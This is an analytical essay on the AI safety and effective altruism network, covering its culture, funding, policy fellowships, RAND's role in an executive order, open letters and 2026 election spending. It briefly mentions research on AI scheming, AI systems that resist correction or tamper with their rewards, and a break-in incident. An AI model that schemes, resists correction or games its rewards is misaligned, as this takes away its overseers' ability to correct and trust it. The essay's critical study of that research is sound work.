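In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) examine four activities that they think hold the AI safety network together: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, writing safety research, and running prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of AI. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. Eventually the student realises that the community that shaped these decisions also influences what companies, journalists and politicians think about AI.

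Ahmed and colleagues argue that the activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that AGI will arrive soon can make a safety career look urgent, and a prize can then draw new researchers to the questions the forecasters raised.

Ahmed described the origin of the study on a podcast, Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). She had noticed this close-knit group as a graduate student at Berkeley, and expected its influence to grow when Sam Bankman-Fried began funding it in 2022. Some of his fund's grants freed computer science professors from teaching for a term, and some recipients treated the money as an ordinary grant without asking what the donor wanted to achieve. She also kept meeting people wearing effective altruist clothing who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Friendship may keep doubters in the movement, but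 their presence also shows that members don't have to accept all its ideas.

Ahmed thinks the network needs stronger disclosure rules, like those for tobacco-funded research. She says forum users have advised one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. However, Joe Carlsmith and Alexander Berger publicly disclosed their own ties.

Ahmed and colleagues studied one community and did not examine AI ethics or any other group in similar depth, so they cannot show that the network is unusually closed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) credits them with documenting a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, but notes that they set no minimum standard for good research. It proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their materials and report attempts to find faults in their work, so that strangers could check the results.

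The critics have an epistemic community too. The study appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL article. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that she had asked around for papers about power in AI that researchers had been unable to publish. Earlier reviewers had called some of them too negative or too general. The editors thought these reviewers were discouraging criticism of computer science, and they had the contributors review one another's work. That doesn't make the papers wrong, but a reader who distrusts safety research because friends review it has the same reason to be careful with these papers.

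### Recruitment

Student groups are now an organised route into AI safety jobs. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that their group placed more than 15 members in such jobs that academic year, which they call exceptional. They advise other groups to look deliberately for talented people on their introductory courses and invest heavily in them. The Centre for Effective Altruism reports in *CEA is growing again* that 25 per cent more people took part in its programmes in 2025 and that it plans to grow faster.

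Some insiders worry about the effects of recruitment. *Now what?*, a LessWrong post, describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which a newcomer reasons that recruiting two similar people does more good than working alone. The post accepts that recruitment is useful but points out that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research.

*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that some participants come to believe AI risk is important without fully understanding why or having encountered strong counterarguments. Organisers who measure success by job placements get no credit for a student who studies the arguments carefully and decides the danger is exaggerated. Deference can continue after people are hired. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, asked participants to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring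 to others' opinions.

### Publishing outside peer review

Many safety researchers post their work on LessWrong or a preprint server and never send it to a journal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which names Coefficient Giving as the magazine's main funder, reports the reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. In 2023, researchers outside universities told David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

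Peer review in machine learning has problems of its own. Overworked reviewers sometimes have ChatGPT write their reviews, and most researchers have seen the important papers online before a conference accepts them. LessWrong can provide quick and detailed criticism, but mostly from people who share the community's assumptions. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors only once existing members trust them, even if they already work in alignment.

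Hiring can also depend on personal trust. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger needs vetting, so it is "just so much easier" to take someone he knows. This saves time but favours people who already live near the network's offices and go to its parties.

The isolation has hurt the research somewhat. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its answers, keep rediscovering old methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper about why academics joined in anyway: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for this research misguided and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers.

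Another group of researchers criticised studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own. They compared these studies to experiments from about fifty years ago, in which scientists who wanted apes to have language saw more of it than was there. They noted that a small, overlapping group of people had written most of the papers on scheming, and that people worried about rogue AI may be too quick to see it. They take the danger seriously and want better methods for studying it. Their objection is weaker against real incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, than against experiments designed by researchers who worry about rogue AI.

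AI companies can discourage researchers from publishing claims about AI's dangers. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. Another former employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish.

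### What effective altruists are like

The 2024 Effective Altruism Survey had 2,078 respondents. About 69 per cent were men and 26 per cent women, and 75 per cent were white. The median age was 31. Among those who named a university, about 30 per cent had attended one of the world's top 25. The movement is therefore much less diverse than the population whose future it discusses, although it has become somewhat more diverse over time. In 2017, 88.5 per cent of respondents were white, and in 2014 the median age was 25.

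Politically, 70 per cent of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 12 per cent in the centre and 4.5 per cent on the right, while 7 per cent called themselves libertarian. These figures fit badly with the idea that effective altruism is a right-wing project, and conservatives have more reason than socialists to be suspicious of the movement on this evidence. But a single left–right scale misses a good deal, since a respondent can favour high taxes and abortion rights and still think a small group of experts should guide AI policy.

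Nobody knows how well the survey represents the movement, because there is no list of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample. People choose whether to answer, and those who are less involved probably answer less often. The number who gave their gender fell by about 41 per cent between 2022 and 2024. One reader suspected that scandals had driven leftists away. Among people the survey's organisers could trace from one survey to the next, those on the left were no more likely to stop responding than those in the centre. Many of those on the left had moved to the centre-left.

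The survey covers effective altruists rather than AI safety researchers. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises answers from about 1,850 respondents on how to divide effort among causes, of which AI is only one. Many people who work on AI safety have never joined the movement and would have no reason to fill in its survey.

### Co-authorship

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within AI safety or AI ethics, but that figure depends on how they labelled people. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove papers that only shared the vocabulary. They then labelled authors by the terms in their papers and kept the 4,564 who had written at least two papers.

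If authors had ignored field when choosing partners, the share would have been about half. The difference is large, but the method exaggerates it. For example, two people whose only papers are two they wrote together about safety will always count as safety researchers who chose each other, because the method labels them by those same papers.

It is also unclear how Roytburg and Miller treated people who work in both fields. They report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations are with one another, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers'. Those figures give exactly 83.1 per cent overall if every author belongs to one field or the other. But about half of the authors had a mixed record, so Roytburg and Miller seem either to have assigned them to one side or to have left them out.

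Their other measures show a weaker division. They counted how many pairs of researchers they could connect through a chain of at most five collaborations:

| Pair | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| A safety researcher and an ethics researcher | 16.9% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |

If the labels had been random, 21.5 per cent of the mixed pairs (one safety researcher and one ethics researcher) would have been connected. The actual share was lower, so there is some separation. But mixed pairs were slightly more likely to be connected than pairs of ethics researchers. This looks more like a fairly well-connected safety field beside a scattered ethics field than two close-knit camps cut off from each other.

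Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the fields depend on a few people, since 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-authorship chains from one field to the other. The figure is still 86.4 per cent when authors are labelled at random, so most of that concentration comes from a few authors having very many collaborators, as in many other fields.

None of these numbers measures the existential-risk network. Only one of the eight groups of safety terms concerns catastrophe and extinction, while others include explainability, human feedback and attempts to trick chatbots. *What holds AI safety together?*, a smaller study of 200 papers, found that a few researchers with several affiliations link the field, often after moving between universities and companies. It calls AI safety a "trading zone", in which institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing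 power but keep their independence. It also cautions that its findings depend heavily on which papers it includes.

### Concern outside the network

The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh is better evidence that people can work on AI safety without joining the network. They sorted the risks in the papers they reviewed into eight types. The least common type, undesirable behaviour, included the few papers directly about existential risk, along with work on machines that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. This result is partly due to the search terms, which included "robust". Engineers use that word for systems that cope with noisy data, so the search was bound to return many papers about noise.

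Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that treating safety and existential risk as the same subject puts off researchers who care about safety but doubt the existential risk. It could also turn people who find the extinction forecasts foolish against safety measures in general.

Many AI researchers outside the network share some of its fears. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group within the network, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and worried people may have been more willing to answer. But the respondents came from across machine learning, so selection by one foundation or a few student groups can't explain their opinions.

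Academics have also become more interested in AI safety. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment very fringe. Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion, but said that safety was now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

### The reception of *Democratising Risk*

In 2021 Cremer and Kemp, who were part of the network, published *Democratising Risk*, which attacked the assumptions behind much of the network's research. Cremer wrote at the time that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. By then it had reached version 28 and more than 20 people had reviewed it. Cremer and Kemp had picked about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical.

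By Cremer's account, many effective altruists judged the paper on its arguments and improved it. Others accused her and Kemp of poor scholarship or bad intentions. Some tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders who held the views it criticised. Senior scholars told the pair privately that people who criticised leading effective altruists could lose their grants from organisations such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked them for writing what they themselves would not have dared to write, and some who agreed with the pair did not want to be named.

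Some reviewers also disputed the argument itself. They said the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or at least did not dominate the field, and that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism. Cremer thought they demanded far more proof than they would from authors with orthodox views. She pointed out that the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones was widely accepted with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it.

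Some of this was probably ordinary, since anyone who sends a paper to ten likely opponents will get some harsh comments, and a paper that criticises colleagues by name will get more. Trying to suppress a paper to protect funding is much harder to defend. Cremer didn't report that any funder had threatened them, and said she didn't know whether the fears were justified. Even if the fears were unjustified, researchers who believe a funder punishes criticism will keep quiet, and the funder may never learn what they think.

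William MacAskill replied publicly that he was sorry about what had happened, and offered to help find money for detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Cremer asked for larger changes. She wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistleblowers, make its funding decisions public and let ordinary members help decide where money goes. Funding has not been broken up in AI safety, where Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) still supplied most of the donated money in 2025.

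### Paid criticism

Open Philanthropy paid people to challenge some of its beliefs. In March 2023 it opened a contest for essays that might change its mind about when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 entries. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a 2022 tournament in which experienced forecasters rated extinction much less likely than specialists did.

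The foundation probably wants to know if its forecasts are wrong, since it rewards evidence against them. But Cremer and Kemp's main complaints are that one donor has too much influence and that "potential" is a poor measure of the future, and these would hardly have fitted the rules of a contest about dates and probabilities. The foundation also chose the winners, so entrants had reason to write what its staff would find persuasive. The organisers of a 2026 competition with about $200,000 in prizes say openly in *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* that the size of an award reflects "how much an entry moves us".

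Prizes also do little for the people Cremer described. An outsider who enters a contest loses only time, but a researcher who depends on a three-year grant may think that a possible prize is not worth the risk of losing the grant.

### Moderates and doomers

Abi Olvera, who discovered effective altruism while working as a diplomat in west Africa, thinks the public is judging the movement by a loud minority. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera 2026), she describes a wing of AI safety that puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 50 per cent. The best-known statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a book whose arguments disappointed MacAskill. Most of the safety researchers Olvera knows work on narrower problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls. Many had no interest in effective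 altruism and joined because they were worried about AI. She thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement.

Olvera also suspects that more of the "doomers" believe the risk is real but smaller than they claim, and express certainty to make people act. This is a more serious charge than being loud, because if she is right, journalists and ministers can't take their stated probabilities at face value. But she bases this suspicion, and her view that everyone else is moderate, on conversations with acquaintances, who are not a random sample.

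A survey of effective altruists and alignment researchers offers some support for her view of the majority. In a discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, its organisers said respondents had expected the community to be more longtermist than their own answers showed it to be. Nearly all respondents were highly engaged, so casual members do not explain the gap. People who overestimate how much their colleagues agree may keep their doubts to themselves, and a confident minority can then seem to speak for everyone. The private thanks Cremer received fit this explanation.

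Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has had friends in the rationalist community for nearly 20 years, makes a criticism that also applies to moderates. In *EA Safety* (Rao 2026), he groups effective altruists, rationalists, existential-risk researchers and parts of the AI industry as the "EA formation". He argues that its members are good at quantifying their uncertainty but bad at doubting the ideas behind their estimates. For example, someone might lower an estimate from 80 to 60 per cent after reading a new paper without asking which futures matter or who has the right to decide. On this view, the dispute between Olvera's colleagues and the doomers shows less diversity than she thinks, because both sides may be arguing about the size of the same risk.

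Rao overstates the uniformity. Cremer and Kemp questioned the network's basic concepts from inside it, and Hendrycks rejects the utilitarianism that Rao would expect to find in AI safety. When asked about doom, the people Olvera knows tend to talk about power grids, biological weapons or the health of democracy rather than give a single number. Rao also thinks it is pointless to argue about who belongs to the formation, which makes his claim hard to test because any dissenter can be counted as an outsider. His best evidence may be that reviewers told Cremer and Kemp the approach they were criticising did not exist.

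## How funded groups reach governments and the press

A donor who wants to change AI policy can pay for a congressional aide, a research report, an open letter, a reporter's salary or an election advertisement. The payment may fall well short of securing the policy the donor wanted, though critics often treat it as proof that the donor succeeded.

A group has access when officials listen to it, which staff lists and meeting records can show. It has influence when an official does something she would not otherwise have done, such as adding a clause to a bill. To show influence, a critic needs drafts from before and after the group became involved, or a comparison with similar officials who never heard from it. Capture is more serious, and Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), define it as regulation that an industry has deliberately and repeatedly turned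 away from the public interest and towards its own. A critic who alleges capture must therefore say which policy would have served the public, and show that officials kept departing from it and that the industry was responsible.

A foundation that wants stricter rules for AI companies could capture an agency, in a looser sense than a regulated industry could, if officials kept following the foundation's philosophy regardless of what the public needed.

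### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that the three senators leading the Senate's AI work under Chuck Schumer each had a fellow. Another fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal and had come directly from OpenAI. Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would make Congress focus on long-term risks and neglect rules that would restrict technology companies now.

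The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in government offices. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, and placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

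Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the AI industry was inserting its own staff into Congress, which he called a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology. It said the host offices direct the fellows' work. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

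Stretton's description is too simple because Horizon is not an AI company, though its largest known donor was then an investor in Anthropic. Lazzaro's word "covertly" is also too strong, since the programme names its fellows and their placements on its website. Horizon's reply is less convincing on how fellows are selected, because people who apply for a fellowship in AI policy probably worry about AI more than the average aide does, even if nobody asks them about it.

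The arrangement clearly provides access, but evidence of influence is harder to find. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, who had a Horizon fellow in his office, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have required makers of advanced chips to serve American customers before foreign ones. Many effective altruists favour such restrictions, but so do many people who simply want to keep the chips from China's army. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Congress left the bill out of that year's final defence act.

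Fellows can have more influence than their titles suggest because Congress has so few specialists. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* that, as of October 2026, no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first. An office without an AI expert has good reason to accept a free one, but its staff may not notice what that expert leaves out.

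Horizon has since expanded. Its recruitment notice, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), offers fellows $130,000 a year and at least $190,000 to a new class of senior fellows, who may advise top decision-makers. A separate programme places experienced people in the executive branch as quickly as possible. Horizon says that more than 90 per cent of its former fellows went on to full-time jobs in policy and government, so a one-year grant can affect who works in Washington long after it ends.

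According to the same notice, most fellows receive several offers and choose one, so some offices that want a fellow go without. A researcher could measure the fellows' influence by comparing bills from those offices with bills from offices that got a fellow. The comparison would be imperfect, because fellows who worry about AI will tend to choose members who already share their concern, but it would be much better than counting placements.

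### A White House adviser's salary

The White House also used the same 1970 law to bring in outside experts. Jason Matheny, the founder of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), joined President Biden's staff in March 2021. He used the law to hire Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, according to records obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's funding and gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan went on to help design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

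Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper concedes that his ties to CSET do not show that its donors dictated his opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy may have helped him gain access to government by making him prominent enough for Matheny to hire, but that would not show that it shaped his opinions.

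Outsiders can't easily tell how common these arrangements are. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* says that agencies don't have to report them to the federal personnel office. A public register of who pays each outside expert would settle many arguments about the practice.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

Matheny left the White House in 2022 and became president of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American government since the 1940s. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped write it.

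In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz demanded an explanation of RAND's role in President Biden's executive order on AI. His letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), collects much of the public evidence. Days before Biden signed the order, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, said that RAND had helped the White House with it. A RAND spokesperson later said he meant initial recommendations for some provisions, but Politico reported that RAND's staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee about six weeks before the signing.

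Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion. The first $5.5 million went to a policy training programme and a research fund, according to Open Philanthropy. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates the other $10.5 million to October, which was probably too late to pay for much of the drafting. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists a further $2.5 million in May 2025, partly for a new centre on China. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House before joining RAND, as VentureBeat notes, so they would probably have had access to officials without any grant.

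The reporting connects RAND mainly to section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security. That section is long and important, but it is one of eight, sections 4 to 11, that contain most of the order's instructions. The other seven cover innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and work with other countries. The White House (2024) said that agencies completed more than 100 actions under the order in its first year, many of which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

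The reporting rule in section 4 is the part closest to the existential-risk network's concerns. It required a company that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The idea may have come from RAND, but another possible source is the promise seven leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 to test their models and share information about the dangers.

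Nobody has published RAND's drafts alongside the final text, so outsiders cannot attribute any particular sentence to RAND. RAND had access, and it very likely influenced section 4, because officials who accept substantial outside drafts usually use some of them.

Cruz goes further in his letter, arguing that the order protected established companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, to which RAND had ties. But the order's reporting rule applied mainly to the biggest developers, and almost every small company was far below the threshold. Matheny had been a trustee of the body that helps oversee Anthropic, but he stepped down in December 2023, nine months before Cruz wrote as if he still held the post. Cruz also calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although most of its money came from Facebook shares. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so any influence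 RAND had on its text was brief.

Cruz made a different accusation, about disclosure, against the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the centre had lobbied American officials without registering as a foreign agent. His request does not establish that anyone broke the law.

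### The British summit

Advisers close to the existential-risk network had an easier route into the British government. In June 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of its new AI taskforce, two months after publishing an essay that warned of a race to build "God-like AI". His advisers included Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The taskforce also worked with the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, both of which had received money from the network's donors.

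In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. More than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups complained beforehand that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, which is good evidence that access was unequal.

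The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which employs its own researchers to test new models. Companies allow this testing voluntarily, and the institute cannot stop a release. Labour kept the institute after defeating Sunak's Conservatives in 2024, which suggests it no longer depended on the people who had advised him. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Many AI ethics researchers would dislike that choice, but ministers justified it on grounds of national security and crime, not the long-term future.

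The network's donors helped to support some of the experts, while the British public paid for the institute. The institute's founding is one of the clearest cases of influence, because Hogarth and his advisers decided much of the taskforce's early work. A critic would need to show that the government would have spent the money differently without them. It might have, although ChatGPT had already made AI urgent for large governments.

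### Three open letters

An open letter costs little to produce, and its effect depends largely on who signs it. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 had famous signatories, including Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and it attracted a great deal of attention. But no leading company took a six-month break from training larger models, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that year.

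In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

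Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million the year before. The money may have paid for staff who collected the signatures, but it can't easily explain why Hinton signed, since he had just left a senior job at Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Von der Leyen's speech shows that the statement reached the top of European politics, but it doesn't show that the statement changed the law. The Commission had proposed the European Union's AI Act two years earlier, mainly to deal with more ordinary risks to safety and rights.

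The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went beyond a pause and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The first signatories again included Hinton and Bengio, but also Prince Harry; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. More than 100,000 people added their names. Neither the United States nor Britain has passed such a ban.

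The second condition is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network wants experts to decide for everyone else, because even a unanimous panel of scientists could not permit superintelligence if the public objected. But the statement does not say who would measure public support or how. An opinion poll, a referendum and a vote in parliament could easily produce different answers, and a ban that most people in one country wanted would still need agreement from other governments.

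### Newsrooms and video

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient Giving helps to fund, pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms. It says its donors have no input into what the reporters write. The center also publishes Transformer, which has run an article on AI safety's insularity. This suggests that the outlet does not simply repeat its donor's opinions.

If a fellowship gives a newspaper a free reporter to cover AI risk, but the paper has to pay for one to cover people whom a computer wrongly denied benefits, it may publish more about AI risk, even if every article is fair. To measure this, someone would have to compare newsrooms with and without a fellow and check whether their other AI coverage shrank.

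The largest known pledges to the press came from Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation, which promised $5 million to ProPublica and $4 million to The Intercept, mostly for reporting on pandemics and biosecurity. It had paid only part of each when his company collapsed in 2022. The foundation had also awarded Vox a grant for a 2023 project. Vox disclosed the grant when it reported on his downfall and said the project was on hold.

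Video can reach people who never read policy articles. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of killer drones. Open Philanthropy has supported Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel with more than 20 million subscribers. Industry groups use the same methods. In November 2025 Build American AI, a non-profit that favours a single national AI law, announced a $10 million advertising campaign.

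Disclosure rules depend on the kind of message. Members of America's Institute for Nonprofit News must name donors who give at least $5,000. Federal consumer rules require influencers paid to praise a chatbot to tell viewers about the payment, but federal election regulators declined in 2023 to require the same of influencers paid to promote a candidate. A creator paid to say that AI will kill everyone, or that regulation will let China win, may therefore have no legal duty to disclose the payment.

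### The 2026 midterms

The two main AI groups in the 2026 elections operated through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors.

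Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit associated with it, on condition that none of the money went to elections. The condition may be less strict in practice, because a gift that covers an organisation's other costs can free the rest of its money for campaigns.

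Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Reported super PAC spending on congressional races was much lower, at $79 million. Most of it came before November, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026).

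The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million (Sledge) to $27 million (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Even the lower figure is about 42 per cent of everything the two networks spent in the primaries.

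Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who used his victory speech to reject both companies and promise to regulate them. Leading the Future spent heavily against Bores and may have helped defeat him, but the seat still went to someone who wants regulation. The result therefore arguably suited the policy aims of Public First, even though it had backed Bores.

After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

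A committee can make its record look better by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that the AI networks modelled themselves on. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent, but its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive races. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by crypto or AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive November races called.

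Those losses do not prove that AI money repelled voters. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, so any group that supported Republicans in close races was likely to do badly. But voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, which is harder to explain by party. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

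A super PAC can influence a politician without winning an election. A member of Congress who saw $8 million spent on ads against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill. The best evidence of this deterrent effect would be a drop in such bills after June, compared with bills on subjects where nobody threatened to spend. The November results should make the threat of such spending less frightening.

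### Compared with corporate lobbying

Companies also influence policy through registered lobbyists, who speak to officials throughout the year. Lazzaro reports that five technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Meta alone reported over $24 million in its filings for 2024.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Nearly $69 million | 2022 |
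| Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND | $16 million | 2023 |
| Good Ventures' gifts to Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 |
| AI super PACs on both sides, congressional races | $79 million | 2025–26 election cycle |
| Cryptocurrency super PACs | About $170 million | 2025–26 election cycle |

The gifts to RAND and Horizon totaled $27.8 million, or about 40 per cent of what the five companies spent on lobbying the year before. The network's supporters can't fairly call themselves tiny compared with the industry when just two grantees received that much. But the money also paid for training and research on subjects other than AI.

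The lobbying figure is also imperfect because it includes work on taxes, privacy and competition law but leaves out the companies' gifts to universities and think tanks and most of what their trade associations spend. By 2026 the balance among individual donors had shifted towards the industry. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave Leading the Future $50 million, more than Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND and its early support for Horizon combined.

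A company has a more obvious reason than a foundation to try to capture a regulator, because it earns money if the regulator leaves it alone. It must also report its lobbying every quarter, so the public can at least see its total spending. A foundation that pays an aide's salary discloses the grant, but the public record may not show which bills the aide worked on.

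## Whether talk of extinction displaces present harms

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that such talk helps technology companies attract investment and weakens calls for regulation. Timnit Gebru and others in AI ethics were saying much the same, and the distraction claim is still one of the most common complaints about the existential-risk network. It covers three possible losses:

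1. People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs.
2. Journalists and funders give those harms less space and money.
3. Legislators pass fewer laws against them.

A lot of attention to extinction is not enough to show that present harms have lost attention, because interest in AI as a whole has grown so much since 2022 that both subjects could have gained.

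### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first version in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

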